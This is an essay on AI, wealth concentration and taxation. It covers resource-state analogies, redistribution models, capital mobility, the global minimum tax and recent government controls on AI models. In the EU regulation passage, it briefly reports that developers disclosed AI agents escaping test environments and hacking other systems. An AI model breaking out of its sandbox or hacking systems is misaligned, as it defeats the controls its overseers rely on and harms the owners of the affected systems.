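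Oil states vary enormously, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI tokens, lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

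Drago and Laine cite research that attributes the generosity of Oman and other Gulf monarchies to the threat of revolt. They expect AI surveillance and drones to remove this threat, so they see little hope in Oman's example. Norway is more encouraging. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and research on other countries also finds that established democracies avoided the political damage oil did elsewhere. Today's rich democracies would start from a position more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's. But Norway's government still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, so its example doesn't show that a democracy can last when it doesn't need its people's work at all.

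### How owners could buy policy

Owners can get the laws they want without abolishing elections. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) argues that AI will do more damage in today's United States than it would have done in the 1950s, when taxes were steeply progressive and antitrust policy was strong. He says American wealth is more concentrated now than in the Gilded Age, and that this concentration is both a cause and an effect of policies that favour the rich.

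Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who makes a similar argument that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to seek political power. Kulveit and colleagues extend this to automation, arguing that companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying for rules that let them replace more.

Senator Sanders' office values the shares that his bill would transfer to the public at $7 trillion. If the current owners spent 1 per cent of that on defeating the bill, they would spend $70 billion, several times what any American election has cost. Each supporter would be fighting for a payment of about $1,000 a year. A few large owners can also organise more easily than millions of people who each have little at stake, and this advantage grows as ownership becomes more concentrated.

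This process could still fail or provoke a reaction. Krugman allows that AI's effects might cause pushback against oligarchy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing while people lose influence. But unrest or economic breakdown could interrupt that progress, and then employers and governments would still need people.

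### Would voters demand more redistribution?

The standard economic model of voting supports a more hopeful view. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013), in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, set out a version in which voters choose a flat tax rate and share the revenue equally. A person with income y ends up with

(1 − τ)y + τȳ − C(τ)ȳ,

where τ is the tax rate, ȳ is average income and C(τ) is the fraction of average income that the economy loses because of the tax. The outcome is the rate that the voter with the middle income prefers, which satisfies

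C′(τ) = 1 − y/ȳ.

Suppose tax revenue is shared equally, and taxing income at rate τ wastes a share C(τ) = τ²/2 of it. A median-income voter who earns 70 per cent of the average then prefers a tax rate of 30 per cent. If automation reduces that voter's income to 10 per cent of the average, the preferred rate rises to 90 per cent. Most voters therefore gain more from redistribution as income becomes more concentrated.

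Trammell and Patel also expect the cost of redistribution to change. High taxes can discourage work and enterprise today, but once machines do the work, governments would no longer need to let people keep large rewards for it. If the cost of taxation in the example fell by half, the voter with 70 per cent of average income would want a tax of 60 per cent instead of 30. Trammell and Patel add that voters may object less to taxing inherited capital income because people see it as less deserved than wages. However, the same essay argues that taxing capital would harm growth more after full automation than it does now, because of its effect on saving.

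Democracies have so far been better at raising taxes than at reducing inequality. Acemoglu and colleagues studied 184 countries between 1960 and 2010 and found that becoming a democracy eventually raises tax revenue as a share of GDP by about 16 per cent (for example, from 20 to 23 per cent), but has no robust effect on inequality. The rich may respond to democracy by lobbying harder or moving their capital abroad, and the middle class may vote for spending that benefits itself more than the poor. The inequality data are also unreliable, so the study could have missed a real effect. None of these countries had an economy without workers. In such an economy, the middle class might vote much more like the poor do now.

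The political scientist Carles Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, also thinks faster growth and democratic governments' ability to respond may soften AI's effects in advanced democracies. A growing economy makes compromise easier, because a government can give workers more without making owners poorer than they were.

### Who would still have power?

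The state has powers that no company can buy outright. It controls the police and the army, decides who may build on a piece of land, and runs the courts that enforce contracts. It can easily use these powers against a data centre, because the owner can't hide the building and needs a permit and a lot of electricity to run it. The owner also relies on the courts to enforce its claim to the profits.

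But a state that can control the owners doesn't have to share what it takes from them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a government that uses machines to police the country and needs no help from its citizens. Such a government could tax AI companies heavily and spend the money on itself. The state's strength is therefore a good reason to doubt that owners will rule, but it gives little assurance that ordinary people will keep their influence.

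Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might also have influence because they can disrupt the economy, even after it no longer depends on them. AI may even spread this power, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. They don't want anyone to be able to cripple the world, but they think a society could deliberately keep enough disruptive power widely spread for people to demand a say, much as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym to stay fit.

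A commenter who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* replied below Trammell and Patel's essay that biological weapons endanger people but not a state that runs on machines. The commenter added that a population capable of mass destruction would be a liability, so a selfish state would have every reason to control it more tightly. These objections are strong, because Trammell and Patel don't describe a form of disruption that would threaten a government without also threatening everyone else, and better surveillance would make such disruption harder to organise.

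A safer approach is to use the influence people have now. *Position* argues that governments should pass a tax on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acemoglu and Robinson's model supports this, since the poor in it gain most by turning a temporary threat into a lasting right. American businesses still pay more than half of their output to workers, so workers and voters still have considerable bargaining power. They would probably do best to ask for something difficult to reverse, such as shares in their own names.

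### How quickly capital could leave

Even a government that wanted to tax its richest owners might find that they had moved their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor who owns the same amount of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment into the other. The low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade if the annual return is 5 per cent, and after no more than a year if it is 100 per cent.

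A simple formula reproduces this and shows what happens when equipment wears out. If r is the yearly return after replacing worn-out equipment, and d is the fraction that wears out each year, a twofold gap opens after t years, where

[(1 + r) / (1 − d)]ᵗ = 1.5.

The investor reinvests everything and builds all the replacements in the low-tax country.

| Return | Equipment that wears out each year | Time until the gap is twofold |
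|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 8.3 years |
| 5% | 7% | 3.3 years |
| 5% | 30% | 1 year |
| 100% | None | 7 months |

The third row is the most worrying because it doesn't depend on explosive economic growth. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the processors used for AI lose about 30 per cent of their value a year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5 to 10 per cent for capital in general. An owner can therefore move a fleet of chips abroad within a year or so just by installing the replacements there.

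For now, shortages of electricity for data centres and skilled workers for factories slow this down. Full automation would remove the need for skilled workers, so factories could go to places where hardly anyone lives. Trammell and Patel add that owners might put productive capital in international waters or in space, outside every country's jurisdiction.

Large countries can fight back against tax havens. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. The threat worked because Switzerland needed American business far more than America needed Swiss banks. After full automation, a haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Drago and Laine describe a milder version of the problem, in which a country that taxes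 AI to pay for a basic income falls behind countries that don't.

If every country charged the same tax, owners would gain nothing by moving. Trammell and Patel have what they call a tenuous hope that AI will help governments agree on a common tax by detecting cheats quickly and making threats of punishment credible.

### The global minimum tax as a test

Governments have already tried to stop one kind of tax competition. In 2021 more than 135 countries and territories joined an initiative that includes a 15 per cent minimum tax on the profits of multinationals with revenue above €750 million, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. The EU adopted its directive in 2022 and Britain passed its law in 2023.

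Ireland shows how the tax works. Its ordinary corporate rate is 12.5 per cent, so a large company with €100 million of Irish profit owes another €2.5 million. Ireland can collect this top-up itself. If it doesn't, back-up rules let the parent company's home country collect it, or failing that, other countries where the company operates. The company would have to pay the money somewhere anyway, so it is in Ireland's own interest to cooperate and collect it.

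Ireland's finance minister, Simon Harris, expects the 15 per cent rate under the OECD top-up tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) reports that the new rate and higher than expected technology profits helped lift corporate tax receipts to a record €10.8 billion in November 2026.

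The agreement's weakness is the United States. President Trump withdrew from it in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the top-ups. Under a compromise reached a year later, American multinationals are exempt from both back-up rules from 2026 because the United States has its own minimum taxes, but they still owe any top-up that the host country collects (EY, 2026). Ireland can therefore go on taxing them at 15 per cent. But a haven that chooses not to collect a top-up can again offer them a lower rate, subject to whatever the United States charges.

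Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, consider the side-by-side agreement better than abandoning the tax. That is reasonable, but the agreement makes it harder to tax the gains from AI this way, because it exempts American companies, including the ones that matter most: Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI.

A corporate minimum tax is also much weaker than the tax on large fortunes that Trammell and Patel want. In the earlier example of diverging fortunes, the richest group's share of wealth rises from 10 to 65 per cent in a century. A new 15 per cent tax on everyone's returns would reduce that 65 per cent to 55, because it slows the growth of all fortunes but the largest still grow fastest. It also took more than four years to get from the 2021 agreement to the compromise of January 2026, long enough for capital earning 100 per cent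 a year to double four times.

Governments are still negotiating broader taxes. A proposed United Nations convention would cover wealthy individuals as well as multinationals, with a separate protocol on cross-border services, including digital ones. Negotiators have three years and nine sessions to finish the convention, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026). The countries in the OECD's global tax talks, many of which are not OECD members, have also asked the organization for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy (Law360, *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*). Neither effort has yet produced a tax that an AI company's owners have to pay.

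### What governments have done about AI

Governments have been much quicker to control AI models than to tax the people who own them. The table lists the main measures by their chief aim. Here, safety means preventing AI systems from causing harm, and security means protecting the state and keeping technology from its rivals.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Chief aim |
|---|---|---|
| US order that Anthropic withdraw two models | In force from 12 June to 1 July | Security |
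| US access to models before release | Voluntary, under an executive order | Security |
| Three major bills in Congress on frontier AI | Not law | Safety |
| EU powers over general-purpose AI models | In force since 2 August | Safety |
| Chinese export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft | Security |
| British and American studies of AI competition | No change to the market so far | Competition |
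| Sanders' bill for public shares in AI companies | Not law | Distribution |
| US investment accounts for newborns | Opening | Distribution, but not specific to AI |

The American government showed its power most clearly in June 2026. An executive order asked developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, but stated that this was not a licence requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nineteen days. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the United States now licenses models in practice.

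The bills in Congress would put such powers into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

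The European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). The largest fine for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, so the investigations would also concern safety.

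China's draft controls cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites or apps, and they simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry says preventing misuse is one of its aims, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The controls could also reduce competition abroad if they delayed the release of Chinese open-weight models, because closed developers elsewhere would face less pressure to cut their prices.

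Competition authorities have mostly studied the market. Akimitsu notes that Britain's main review dealt with foundation models and considered compute only as a barrier to entry, while the US Federal Trade Commission has examined partnerships between cloud companies and developers. Neither country's authority can do much about the most concentrated layers, such as lithography and gallium, because the suppliers are in other countries. Governments therefore use export controls and subsidies there, mainly for national security, and any benefit to competition is incidental.

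### Control over releases and the will to share

The American record suggests that government control over AI models isn't a step towards sharing the wealth. In January 2026 the administration won an exemption for American multinationals from much of the global minimum tax, and five months later it made one of the country's leading AI companies withdraw its best products. The exemption doesn't prove that the administration would refuse to tax these companies at home, since it had objected to other countries taxing American income. But it clearly didn't treat controlling AI and taxing its profits as one policy.

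Controlling releases is also much easier politically. A government can stop a dangerous model without deciding who should own the company, and the owners lose only the sales they would have made in the meantime. Sanders' bill, by contrast, would take half of their shares. The three safety bills don't change who owns the companies, which may be one reason the SAFE AI Act could attract a Republican backer.

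Some controls could even make the owners richer. Established developers can handle an approval process more easily than start-ups can. A company that depends on officials' permission also has more reason to lobby them. The public would need to know how officials decide to notice favouritism, but in early November the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

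Grogan sees the government's exclusion of Anthropic from federal contracts in February as part of a long pattern of states taking control of technologies with military uses. On that view, the government will keep tightening its control of AI regardless of who profits. The June withdrawal fits this pattern better than a plan to limit private wealth.

Still, a later government with different aims could find the powers useful. A tax on AI would be easier to enforce if a regulator already knew who trains the largest models and where the chips are. OpenAI has also discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company, and an administration that can delay a model's release is in a good position to ask for more. Congress would still have to decide whether ordinary people received any of the income from the government's shares.
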